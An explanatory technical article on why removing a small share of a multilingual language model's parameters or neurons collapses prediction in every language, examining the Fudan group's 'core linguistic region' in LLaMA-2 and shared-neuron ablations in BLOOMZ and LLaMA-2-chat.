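# Collapse in all languages at once after removing shared neurons or parameters from a language model

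## Neurons, ablation and the two explanations of collapse

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers often study what a part of the network does by deleting it and checking what the model can no longer do. In multilingual models, deleting a small share of the network can ruin prediction in nearly every language tested. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, report a clear case from LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They ranked the parameters by importance on text in six languages and set the top 3% of each weight matrix to zero. On Arabic text, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 6.8 to about 127,000. Zeroing a random 3% instead raised it to 7.9. The targeted removal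 raised perplexity above 40,000 in all eleven languages in that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that they had found a "core linguistic region", a small part of the model that holds the competence its languages share. Another explanation is that the model may need those parameters to process anything at all, so removing them would make every language fail. Choosing between the two explanations requires knowing exactly what the experimenters delete and what a perplexity of 127,000 means.

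### The parts of a transformer

LLaMA-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: common words, fragments of words, single characters, and bytes for characters that it does not know. The vocabulary of LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, according to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's own description of the model. An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. (Zhang and colleagues left this table alone.)

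Each token's vector now travels through a stack of layers. A layer consists of an attention block and a feed-forward block, and LLaMA-2-7B has 64 blocks in all. Every block reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where $H_i$ holds the vectors that enter block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block's computation. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and each of its coordinates a dimension. Since blocks can only add, a large value that an early block writes into a dimension stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

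Tokens exchange information only through attention. For each token, the block computes a query, a key and a value vector. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value flows to the first, and a mask prevents flow from later tokens to earlier ones.

The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the classic form, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) made popular as a way of reading these blocks, it compares the input $x$ with a long list of stored vectors $k_i$ (the keys) and adds up a matching list of output vectors $v_i$ (the values):

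$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i A_i v_i, \qquad A_i = \mathrm{Act}(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{Act}$ is a simple non-linear function, and $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. The activation changes with every input, whereas the output vector $v_i$ stays fixed after training. A neuron with activation 0 adds nothing to the residual stream, and one with activation 2 adds twice its output vector. LLaMA-2 uses a variant in which two matrices, the gate-projection and the up-projection, each produce a number for every neuron. The activation is the up-projection's number multiplied by a non-linear function of the gate-projection's number. A third matrix, the down-projection, holds the output vectors.

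Normalization is the least glamorous part, and it matters a good deal for the question of collapse. Before a block reads the residual stream, RMSNorm rescales each vector to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

with $d$ the number of dimensions. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, all of size 1 except for one of size 1,000. The large coordinate uses up nearly the whole length, and normalization shrinks the others to about 0.06. Set the large one to zero and the others return to 1, some sixteen times what the next block received before. So the loss of a single number can change every other number that a block reads, whatever the language of the text. The example is less artificial than it looks, because Sun and colleagues find values in real models that exceed the typical scale by several orders of magnitude.

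After the last block, the model applies one more normalization and then a final matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. It turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Three things called a neuron

In the feed-forward formula, a neuron is a hidden value $A_i$. *Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in this sense and counts a neuron as active when $A_i$ is above zero. Deleting a neuron removes the term $A_i v_i$ from the sum and leaves the other terms unchanged.

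Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, define a neuron much more broadly, as any single row or column of any parameter matrix, including those in attention, and deactivate it by setting the whole row or column to zero. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) adopted this definition in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*. It leads to some double counting in the feed-forward block. As Zhao and colleagues point out, deactivating the $k$-th neuron of the up-projection has the same effect as deactivating the $k$-th neuron of the down-projection, because both remove the contribution of the $k$-th hidden value. In the attention block, a row or column does not correspond to a hidden value. Zeroing one in the query matrix changes how strongly tokens attend to each other.

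"Neuron" can also mean an output coordinate, one of the numbers that a block adds to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues use it this way in an appendix, where they treat a column of the down-projection, or of the matrix that ends the attention block, as a neuron's input weights. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seems to use the same meaning when it reports that most of its "critical neurons" are in the down-projection. The paper treats neurons of the up- and gate-projections separately, and masking a thousand of those did far less damage in three small models than masking a handful in the down-projection. This difference would be hard to understand if a down-projection neuron were one of the matrix's inputs, because those inputs are the hidden values that the up- and gate-projections produce.

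A hidden value contributes a little to every dimension of the block's output. An output coordinate is the sum of all the hidden values' contributions to one dimension, so zeroing it removes the block's whole effect on that dimension. Chen and colleagues estimate that about 0.3% of neurons are important in all the languages they studied, while Qin and colleagues ruin a model of 72 billion parameters by masking three neurons. These figures don't show that Qin and colleagues searched more precisely, because the two groups counted different things. The safest general word for whatever an experimenter removes, down to a single parameter, is "unit".

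### Ablation and perplexity

Ablation means removing a unit's contribution to see what the model then fails to do. Experimenters usually set the unit's value to zero, though some substitute its average, which can give a different result. They do not retrain the model before testing it, so the remaining parts receive inputs unlike any in training.

The usual test is perplexity. Take a text of $T$ tokens. At each position the model assigns some probability $p_t$ to the token that actually comes next, and

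$$\mathrm{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t, \qquad \mathrm{perplexity} = e^{\mathrm{loss}}$$

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Perplexity is also 1 divided by the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token. The intact LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 6.8 on Arabic, a loss of 1.9 nats, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 15%. After the random removal, the model is slightly worse at Arabic, with a loss of 2.1 nats and a typical probability of about 13%.

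A model that gave each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats, and a perplexity of exactly 32,000. After the targeted removal, LLaMA-2 has a perplexity of about 127,000, or a loss of 11.8 nats. Its typical probability for the correct token is a quarter of what uniform guessing would assign. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the missing share has gone to wrong tokens. The damaged model is therefore confidently wrong, not just uninformed. Even uniform guessing is a weak baseline, since a model that used only the overall frequency of each token would have a perplexity well below 32,000.

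This is a small clue about what the ablation does. If it only erased what the model had learned about Arabic, the predictions would probably be vague and the perplexity would be near or below the guessing level. Confident error looks more like the result of later layers receiving inputs far outside their normal range. The clue isn't conclusive, because losing a truly linguistic component could also disrupt those inputs.

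Above the guessing level, a higher perplexity no longer means that a model has lost more of its language ability. Qin and colleagues report a perplexity of about $6 \times 10^{21}$ for Gemma-7B, a Google model, after masking three neurons. This equals a loss of 50 nats per token and reflects how extreme the model's wrong scores have become. Perplexity is also based on an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model that predicted half the tokens perfectly and gave the other half a probability of one in 16 billion would have a perplexity of 127,000 too.

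Perplexity figures also don't compare well across languages. The intact LLaMA-2-7B scores 6.8 on Arabic and 17.1 on Spanish. This is more likely because the tokenizer cuts Arabic script into smaller pieces, each easier to predict, than because a model trained mainly on English is so much better at Arabic. The meaningful comparison is between perplexity in the same language before and after ablation. If it rises by orders of magnitude and the model can no longer usefully predict text in that language, the model has collapsed in that language.

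### Shared substrate or generic importance

According to the shared-substrate hypothesis, the removed units carry out language processing common to all languages. Chen and colleagues make the boldest version of this claim. They identify neurons whose removal changes the output beyond a threshold in each of six languages. Deactivating these neurons raises perplexity in all six, while deactivating the same number of random neurons has little effect. In recent models, it also does far more damage than deactivating neurons that pass the threshold for a given language but not for all six. From this they infer a "core language-agnostic parameter space" that supports abstract thought.

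Some researchers who are sympathetic to the general idea do not accept overlap as evidence for it. Zhao and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the paper by Chen and colleagues, argued in 2024 that the neurons other languages share with English are merely a subset of the language-specific ones. In their view, the units for general understanding and reasoning are among the neurons their method does not detect.

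According to the generic-importance hypothesis, the model needs the removed units for any input, linguistic or not. This could be true, for example, of a unit whose value is nearly the same for every text. Such a unit can convey almost nothing about the language or the content, yet all the later layers have learned to work in its presence. According to Sun and colleagues, the extreme values in the residual stream, together with normalization, produce nearly constant vectors that act as "implicit parameters" of the model. Which units are indispensable seems to depend on the model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing the weights of largest magnitude does no harm in some recent models, so a weight's size alone does not show whether it is indispensable.

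Both hypotheses predict the Arabic result and the same result for Korean and Spanish. Removing a random 3% doesn't distinguish between them either. It shows that the result depends on which 3% is removed, which is compatible with both hypotheses.

The two explanations predict different results on input that is not language, such as a string of random tokens written out twice. The string has no grammar or meaning, but an intact model can predict the second copy from the first. If the removed units form a linguistic core, the model should keep much of this copying ability while failing on sentences in every language. If the units are generic, copying should fail too.

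A wide range of benchmarks cannot replace such a test. Qin and colleagues masked between three and seven neurons in three models of about 70 billion parameters, and scores fell to zero on all seven of their benchmarks, including code generation and mathematics. They take this as proof that the neurons control "core language processing functions". But a model that can no longer produce text will fail any test that requires a written answer, so we would also expect zeros if the neurons were important to the model in general. The same problem affects *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025), which masks neurons in the down-projection of models that take images as well as text. Perplexity rises at least a thousandfold, and the match between image and text also deteriorates, which is unavoidable if the text is gibberish.

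The answer may also be mixed. Three percent of seven billion parameters is about 200 million, and a set that large has room for both kinds of unit. Some units also fall between the two. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares the neurons that matter for a language in ordinary text with those that matter when the text is shuffled. In two Llama-3 models, zeroing the neurons on both lists does much more damage than zeroing the same number of random neurons. The Hindi output becomes garbled, which suggests to the paper's authors that these neurons help fit word fragments together into correct spelling. This function is linguistic, so generic importance does not describe it well, but it is also far from abstract thought. When an experimenter removes a large set at once, a few generic units in it may be enough to make the model collapse, whatever the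 rest of the set was doing.

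## The core linguistic region of LLaMA-2

The idea that LLaMA-2 has a core linguistic region comes from two papers by a group at Fudan University. In one of them, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for a counterpart to the language areas of the human brain. (A different group wrote *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, though the lead authors share a surname.) After they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on up to 5,000 Chinese instructions, the model mixed English, Japanese and Russian words into its Chinese answers, but the answers still made sense. From this, they guessed that the model stores the general patterns of language in one place. They also argued, from exam benchmarks, that it stores knowledge somewhere else.

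Four months later, Zhang and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on the 2023 paper, released a follow-up. They kept the models, the languages and most of the experiments, but replaced the rule for finding the region. The follow-up passed peer review and appeared in August 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

### Scoring seven billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues call a parameter important if zeroing it changes the loss a lot:

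$$I_j = |L(\theta) - L(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0)|$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\theta_j$ for one of them and $L$ for the loss on some body of text. Measuring $I_j$ directly would take a separate run of the model for each parameter, so they estimate it from the gradient. The gradient $g_j$ is the rate at which the loss changes as $\theta_j$ changes, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every parameter at once. Zeroing a parameter moves it by $-\theta_j$. The Taylor expansion of the loss around the intact model is therefore

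$$L(\theta \mid \theta_j = 0) = L(\theta) - g_j\theta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{jj}\theta_j^2 - \dots$$

where $h_{jj}$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes. If we drop everything after the gradient term, the importance becomes

$$I_j \approx |g_j\theta_j|$$

(The paper prints the expansion around $\theta_j = 0$, but the gradients come from the intact model, so the version above fits the procedure better.)

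If parameter $a$ has value 0.5 and gradient 0.02, and parameter $b$ has value 0.01 and gradient −0.3, their scores are 0.010 and 0.003. A small change to $b$ would affect the loss fifteen times as much as the same change to $a$, but $a$ ranks higher because zeroing it means moving it fifty times as far. Removing $a$ would lower the loss by an estimated 0.010, while removing $b$ would raise it by an estimated 0.003. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't show that removing the higher-ranked parameter should help.

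The formula comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts it can spare. *PLATON* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2022), which the Fudan group cites, uses exactly this product, and *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) uses its square. For pruning, the formula only has to identify the least important parts correctly. Molchanov and colleagues delete the filters with the smallest scores, usually about 2% at a time, and retrain the network between rounds. They do this because a filter's contribution changes as its neighbors are removed. The Fudan group instead removes the highest-scoring parameters in one step and doesn't retrain.

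A straight-line estimate is reliable only near the point where it was made. Suppose that the curvature is 2 for both parameters in the example. The second-order term for $a$ is then $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25$, so removing $a$ raises the loss by 0.24 where the score's formula predicted a drop of 0.01. When several parameters go at once, they also interact. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) gives the expansion for a whole set $S$, which amounts to

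$$\Delta L \approx -\sum_{j \in S} g_j\theta_j + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \in S}\sum_{k \in S} h_{jk}\theta_j\theta_k$$

The terms with $j \neq k$ measure how much removing one parameter changes the effect of removing another. If $h_{ab} = 1$, the pair $a$ and $b$ adds 0.005, more than $b$ adds by itself. The 200 million parameters in a 3% removal form about 20 quadrillion pairs, and the score omits all of them. Even the second-order formula would fail here, because it is a local approximation and the loss on Arabic rose by about ten nats, too large a change for such an approximation.

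In a fully trained model, the average gradient on the training data is close to zero, so the first-order term should be too. *MoreauPruner* (2024) repeats the usual explanation for why this doesn't happen in language models, which is that the text used for scoring lies outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues compute their scores during further training on new text and add up the absolute values as they go, so positive and negative gradients can't cancel. A parameter whose gradient changes sign between batches can therefore build up a high score even if the predicted effect of removing it, averaged over the text, is zero.

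The score still has some use despite these limitations. Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their estimates and measured importance in image networks. But a high rank is weak evidence about what any particular parameter does, so the case for a core region has to rest on the effects of removing parameters.

### Removal in thirty languages

Zhang and colleagues further trained the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA-2 on 100,000 samples in each of six languages: Arabic, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese. The core region consists of the parameters with the highest scores summed over all six. They removed this region and measured the effect in 30 languages, comparing it with the effects of removing random parameters and of zeroing the lowest-scoring ones.

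These are the results for five languages in the 7B model:

| Language | Intact | Lowest 3% removed | Random 3% removed | Highest 1% removed | Highest 3% removed | Highest 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 7.7 | 8.4 | 512,756 | 16,573 | 46,197 |
| Arabic | 6.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 | 67,579,496 | 127,208 | 112,505 |
| Russian | 12.1 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 17,596,800 | 170,777 | 102,640 |
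| Tamil | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 20,660,974 | 381,071 | 173,728 |
| Swahili | 75.9 | 75.9 | 89.4 | 7,875,009 | 29,234 | 77,765 |

Both models collapsed in all 30 languages. After the 3% removal, perplexity was at least 16,000 for every language in both models. The test sets differ greatly in size (Swahili has 630 tokens, Portuguese 7.6 million), but this hardly matters with effects this large. The amount of text used to find the region hardly matters either. With 10,000 samples per language instead of 100,000, the 3% removal still raised perplexity on Arabic to 115,398.

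The strongest evidence for a shared core is that the region was found using only six of the 30 languages, yet the other 24, including English, Tamil and Finnish, also need it. The same would be true if the region were a part of the model that every input depends on.

Removing the highest-ranked 1% of parameters gives far worse figures than removing 3% or 5%. On Arabic, the loss is 18.0 nats after the 1% removal, 11.8 after 3% and 11.6 after 5%. If the ranking measured each parameter's share of the model's language ability, the loss should grow with each further cut. But all three losses are above the guessing level, where perplexity stops tracking ability. The results show that removing 1% is enough to cause the collapse, but they don't establish the size of the core region, because removing a much smaller part of that 1% might have done the same damage.

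### A different rule in 2023

The 2023 paper located the region by fine-tuning LLaMA-2 separately on each of the six languages and comparing each parameter with its original value. About 1% of the parameters changed by no more than 3% of their value in any of the six runs. The paper's rationale is that a pretrained model has already learned the basic rules of human language, so fine-tuning on new text that follows those rules should not need to change the parameters that encode them.

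The region was thus the set with the *smallest* changes, and the paper labels it "Bottom". In the 2024 paper the region is the set with the *highest* scores, under the label "Top". Anyone who compares the tables has to swap the two words. With that done, the results look much alike. Perturbing the least-changed 1% of the 7B model took perplexity on Chinese to 71,138, while perturbing the most-changed 1% or a random 1% left it at 6.8. At 3%, all 30 languages collapsed. (The authors do not define "perturb" exactly, so the 2023 figures may not come from zeroing.)

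The 2023 and 2024 rules lead to the same outcome, but they are not fully independent, because both favor large weights. The 2023 rule divides a parameter's change by its size. If a weight of 1 and a weight of 0.01 both move by 0.001, the first has changed by 0.1% and the second by 10%, so large weights tend to count as stable. The 2024 score multiplies the gradient by the parameter's size, which also favors large weights. The rules treat small gradients in opposite ways. A parameter with a tiny gradient hardly moves in training, which puts it in the 2023 region, but it also gets a low score, which keeps it out of the 2024 region. The two regions are therefore most likely to have large weights in common.

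### From 200 million parameters to one

When Zhang and colleagues plotted the top 5%, the region was concentrated in certain rows and columns of the weight matrices, in both attention and feed-forward blocks. So they tried removing only those rows and columns.

To read the results, one needs to know what a line in an attention matrix is. An attention block divides its work among heads, which each compute their own queries, keys and values. One side of every attention matrix therefore belongs to the heads and the other side to the residual stream. A line on the heads' side is a small part of one head, and a line on the other side is a dimension of the residual stream. The columns of the down-projection, in the papers' layout, are also dimensions of the residual stream. In the 7B model, with an intact perplexity of about 6.4, the removals had these effects:

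| Lines removed per matrix | Attention, heads' side | Attention, residual-stream side | Attention, heads' side, plus down-projection columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 168 | 848 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 68,554 | 72,594 |
| 5 | 62.8 | 4,260 | 48,002 |
| 10 | 875 | 68,170 | 62,760 |
| 10 at random | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Damaging three of the 4,096 rows or columns in the attention matrices is enough to cause a collapse if they include dimensions of the residual stream. On the attention heads' side of the matrices, the damage grows gradually and stays far smaller. Also damaging the matching columns of the down-projection raises perplexity from 9.7 to 848 in one case and from 875 to 62,760 in another. Zhang and colleagues noticed the difference between the two sides of the attention matrices and conjectured that the features in the residual stream dimensions are "tightly linked with the model's linguistic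 competence". They may be right, but every block reads the residual stream for every purpose, so disturbing it is about the least specific way to damage a transformer.

In the 13B model, which has 5,120 dimensions, the researchers then re-initialized the key dimensions one at a time, putting random values in each layer's attention output matrix and down-projection. Re-initializing dimension 2100 or 4743 did much more harm than re-initializing any of the others. Doing the same to dimension 2800 or 4200, both picked at random, did almost no harm.

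The most striking result concerns a single weight in LLaMA-2's RMSNorm layers. RMSNorm rescales the vector and multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, which starts at 1 before training.

Resetting a single weight to 1 raised the 13B model's perplexity on Chinese text from 5.9 to 83,224. The weight is for dimension 2100 in the normalization before the attention block of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero). The intact model continues "Fudan University is located in" by naming Shanghai, while the model with that weight multiplied by four produces strings of "tet" and "tett".

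This well-known result is easy to misread, because nothing was removed. Multiplying the weight by 4 gives a perplexity of 258, multiplying it by 10 gives 4,363, and setting it to 1 gives 83,224. If the damage grows with the weight, the trained value must be below 0.1, and the reset makes it more than ten times larger. The model seems to have learned to scale dimension 2100 down before attention, and the reset undid this. The layer 0 results, which only the 2023 paper reports, fit this explanation well. Neither the reset nor the multiplication by 10 has any effect there (perplexity is 5.866 both times). Layer 0 normalizes the token's embedding before any block has added to it, so the dimension presumably holds nothing unusual yet. On this account, the parameter works more as a scaling factor than as a store of grammar, so a bad value would ruin Python as well as Chinese.

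### The objection about outlier dimensions

Many transformers have a few outlier dimensions, whose weights or activations are far larger than the rest, and a model may need them to process any input. Both Fudan rules favor large parameters, so the core region is likely to contain these dimensions. Removing them might be enough to cause the collapse, even if the other 99% of the region contributes nothing.

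Zhang and colleagues respond by repeating the removal of important dimensions component by component, once including the outlier dimensions and once sparing them. Damage that persists when the outliers are spared can't be due to their removal.

The result for the rows of the feed-forward matrices does not support their case. Removing ten dimensions, outliers included, gives a perplexity of 524,868, and sparing the outliers lowers it to 45. In nats, the loss falls from 13.2 to 3.8, compared with roughly 1.8 for the intact model, so sparing the outliers prevents about four fifths of the added loss. A model with a perplexity of 45 is badly impaired, but it has arguably not collapsed, because it still predicts text.

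The outliers do not account for the remaining fifth, which is two extra nats per token from removing ten dimensions, far more than random removal causes. The paper has stronger evidence from the heads' side of the attention matrices. Lines on that side are not coordinates of the residual stream, so removing them doesn't delete an outlier dimension, yet removing ten of them raised perplexity to 875 in the 7B model and to 119 in the 13B model. The score evidently picks up more than outliers, but whether the rest is linguistic remains an open question. The outliers still look like the main cause of the most extreme figures, at least in the feed-forward rows.

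### What the model relearns

If the region holds linguistic competence, a model without it should have to learn language again. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the 7B model. They zeroed the highest-scoring 1% of parameters, trained the damaged model on Chinese text from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and measured perplexity on other Chinese text and on English from the Falcon web corpus. In one version the zeroed parameters could change during training, and in the other they stayed frozen at zero. As a control, they zeroed and froze the lowest-scoring 1%, whose removal had done no damage before training.

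English perplexity developed as follows:

| Chinese training samples | Region zeroed, trainable | Region zeroed, frozen | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,244,070 | 4,244,070 | 14.0 |
| 2,000 | 14.4 | 158,431 | 14.5 |
| 20,000 | 19.0 | 32,506 | 18.7 |
| 50,000 | 31.6 | 12,455 | 29.0 |
| 200,000 | 449 | 5,302 | 488 |

With the region trainable, 2,000 Chinese samples repaired the model's English completely. With the region frozen, Chinese recovered (from 674 after 2,000 samples to 6.2 after 200,000) but English did not. In the last row, after 200,000 Chinese samples, even the control had forgotten most of its English, so the frozen model's 5,302 should be compared with the control's 488, not with 14. The gap is much clearer after 20,000 samples, at 32,506 against 18.7.

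The paper presents this as evidence for a shared core. It argues that when the region is frozen, the model has to relearn the basic rules of language elsewhere, and because this training uses only Chinese text, the new rules suit only Chinese. When the region is trainable, the model rebuilds its competence there, and English returns along with Chinese. The paper concludes that the region "encodes generalizable fundamental linguistic competence".

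Training on 2,000 samples of Chinese repaired the model too quickly to have taught it English. A perplexity of 14.4 on English requires English vocabulary, spelling, syntax and considerable knowledge about the world, all of which must have survived in the 99% of the model outside the group. The training restored some condition that the rest of the model needs in order to work. If the samples were 512 tokens long, the maximum in another of the paper's experiments, they come to about a million tokens, against the two trillion on which Meta trained LLaMA-2. With the batch size of that same experiment, 256, the repair would have taken about eight updates of the parameters. It is quite plausible that so few updates could readjust a few badly scaled values, much more so than that they could rebuild the foundations of human language.

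The data are consistent with a core region that holds abstract rules, if those rules are compact enough for Chinese text to restore them and the details of English lie elsewhere. But most linguistic knowledge would then have been outside the region all along, and the region's role would be hard to distinguish from generic support.

The frozen version is harder for a skeptic to explain. If the model had merely lost some generic ingredient, we might expect any successful repair to help all languages, but Chinese recovered while English stayed broken. The frozen zeros may block the simple repair, so that training has to compensate for the damage in ways that depend on Chinese input. The experiment can't settle this because it trains on only one language. Training on mixed Chinese and English text would show how far the repair depends on the training language, and checking the trainable parameters'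 values after 2,000 samples would show whether training rebuilt the region or only made a small correction.

The pattern is robust. It recurs when the group removes 5% instead of 1% (English perplexity falls from 66,878 to 14.4 after 2,000 samples), and the 2023 paper found it with its own region, where English perplexity fell from 31,760 to 13.9.

### Regions for single languages

The score can also find parameters that matter to one language more than to others. Zhang and colleagues took the highest-scoring 1% for each of the six languages separately and subtracted everything that also appeared in the sets of the other five:

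$$S_l^* = S_l - \bigcup_{l' \neq l} S_{l'}$$

They then zeroed what remained. Removing the Russian region raised perplexity on Russian from 12.1 to 41.4 and on Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6, while Arabic went only from 6.8 to 7.1 and Spanish from 17.1 to 17.9. The other five regions behaved similarly:

| Region removed | Effect on that language | Other languages with a marked effect |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 6.8 → 135 | Persian 6.5 → 43.4 |
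| Spanish | 17.1 → 64.5 | Italian 14.9 → 27.0, Portuguese 15.3 → 26.9 |
| Vietnamese | 5.8 → 27.8 | none |
| Korean | 5.0 → 13.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 15.1 |
| Chinese | 8.6 → 12.1 | Japanese 10.9 → 12.9 |

Removing a single language's region does the kind of damage expected from losing something linguistic, because the damage is selective, follows recognizable similarities between languages, and is moderate. Arabic loses 3 nats without its own region, compared with nearly 10 without the core region. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) reaches a similar result by a different method, based on how often neurons are active in each language. It finds small sets of neurons that individual languages depend on in LLaMA-2 and in two other model families, BLOOM and Mistral.

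"Family" is probably the wrong word in the Fudan group's term "monolingual family" regions. Persian shares a script with Arabic, but it is an Indo-European language, more closely related to Spanish. Japanese shares characters with Chinese and word order with Korean, but isn't in the same family as either. Russian and Ukrainian share both a family and an alphabet, so they can't separate the effect of one from that of the other. Polish and Czech could, because they are Slavic languages written in Latin letters. Both were among the 30 test languages, but the results for the single-language regions cover only eleven languages and leave them out.

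The subtraction matters more than the regions for the question of a shared core. It shows, to the score's credit, that the score responds to linguistic differences. But it also removes whatever all six languages have in common before the test begins. The authors intend this, since they want to exclude the core region and the critical dimensions. This step would remove a true linguistic core, but it would also remove a set of outlier dimensions. The selective results therefore support only the part of the ranking that differs between languages.

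### Freezing the region against forgetting

The last experiment tested whether freezing the core region reduces catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a model trained further on one language to get worse at others. Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, once with all parameters free to change and once with the top 5% frozen at their original values. At the higher of two learning rates, both versions learned Arabic equally well, reaching a perplexity of 3.57 with all parameters free and 3.56 with the region frozen. English perplexity ended at 20.6 with all parameters free and 18.8 with the region frozen. The difference was much larger for Chinese, at 563 against 91. At the lower learning rate, freezing made little difference.

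Freezing the region partly protects languages that are not part of the training, but perplexity on Chinese is still 91, compared with 8.6 for the intact model. This result is useful whichever explanation of the region is correct, because disturbing the parameters would hurt Chinese whether they encode universal grammar or keep the whole network working. The researchers compared freezing only with training everything, so one can't tell whether freezing some other 5% of the parameters would have helped as well. They doubt that freezing suits large datasets and would rather limit how far the region's parameters can move.

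All these removals and repairs were done on two sizes of a single model family. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave open whether larger models, or models with a different architecture, behave the same way. Results differed even between the two sizes. Removing ten dimensions on the residual-stream side of attention raised perplexity to 68,170 in the 7B model and 5,841 in the 13B model. Dimension 4743, one of the two most destructive in the 13B model, has no counterpart in the 7B model, which has only 4,096 dimensions.

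## Neurons shared across languages and what happens without them

Whereas the Fudan group started with importance, other researchers first look for neurons that respond to every language they test, or that matter for every one. They then check what the model can do without those neurons. Their work covers more than twenty models, but the results are hard to compare because each group defines a shared neuron differently.

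### Positive in every translation

Wang and colleagues give a model the same question in ten languages and record the feed-forward activations at the last token, the position from which the model predicts its answer. For question $s$ and layer $l$, the all-shared neurons are those with a positive activation in every language $p$:

$$N_{\text{all}}^{s,l} = \bigcap_{p}\,\{\, i : A_{i,p}^{s,l} > 0 \,\}$$

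For a given question, a neuron is partial-shared if it is positive in several languages but not all, specific if it is positive in just one, and non-activated if it is positive in none.

The main test used BLOOMZ-7B, a model that follows instructions in dozens of languages, and XNLI, a benchmark that gives a premise and a statement and asks whether the statement is true, false or inconclusive. The researchers set one class of neurons to zero at a time. These are the percentages of correct answers in four of the nine languages they report:

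| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | English | German | Turkish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 53.8 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 51.1 |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 16.7 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
| Partial-shared | 10.3% | 52.9 | 40.4 | 36.1 | 50.0 |
| Specific | 3.1% | 53.7 | 41.7 | 35.3 | 49.3 |
| Non-activated | 76.7% | 36.6 | 31.6 | 28.3 | 23.5 |
| Random | 25% | 52.6 | 41.7 | 36.2 | 49.7 |
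| Random | 75% | 36.0 | 28.7 | 23.0 | 32.9 |

Removing the all-shared neurons ruins the scores in every language, while removing a random 25% does almost nothing. Removing the partial-shared neurons, a slightly larger group, is also harmless. Neurons that are positive in all ten languages therefore clearly matter more than others. But they make up about a tenth of the model's feed-forward neurons, which is a large share for something one might call a core.

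The scores are strangely low. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that could no longer compare two sentences but still answered with one of the three words would score about 33%. The damaged model scores 3.5% in German and 1.4% in Turkish, so it almost certainly produced something other than a valid answer most of the time. Turkish shows this most clearly because the intact model scores only 34.9% there, hardly better than guessing. It had almost no skill at Turkish inference to lose, so the drop came from losing the ability to give an answer of the expected kind.

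The bottom row of the table shows the model with a random 75% of its neurons removed. It scores 36.0% in English, so it can no longer do the task either, but it still seems to answer in the right format. A random 75% includes about three quarters of the all-shared neurons, so removing most of them along with most of the other neurons is apparently less harmful than removing all of them and nothing else. One possible reason is that random removal shrinks all parts of a block's output by a similar proportion, which roughly preserves its direction, whereas removing only positive activations changes the direction. Later layers would then receive unfamiliar inputs, regardless of what the removed neurons did.

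The all-shared neurons also write more into the residual stream than others do. Wang and colleagues measure a neuron's share of its block's output as

$$CS_i = \frac{|A_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_j |A_j|\,\lVert v_j \rVert}$$

and find the highest average among the all-shared neurons. They also take the product of each neuron's output and the embedding of the correct answer, which is positive if the neuron pushes the model toward that answer and negative if it pushes the model away. In English, on a task about edited facts, this product runs from −0.94 to 1.85 for all-shared neurons and only from −0.16 to 0.22 for partial-shared ones. So the all-shared neurons push hard in both directions. A random set of equal number pushes much less, which makes random removal a lenient comparison.

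The result also holds in LLaMA-2-7B-chat, where all-shared neurons make up a larger share of the total, 22.4%. Removing them lowers English accuracy from 59.1% to 3.0%. Removing a random 25% of neurons is no longer harmless, as it lowers English accuracy to 46.1%. The name "non-activated" is misleading, because removing that class, 55% of the neurons, lowers German accuracy from 47.6% to 13.8% in the same experiment, while removing a random 55% lowers it to 30.2%. The activation functions in both models let some negative values through, so these neurons still make many small contributions that add up.

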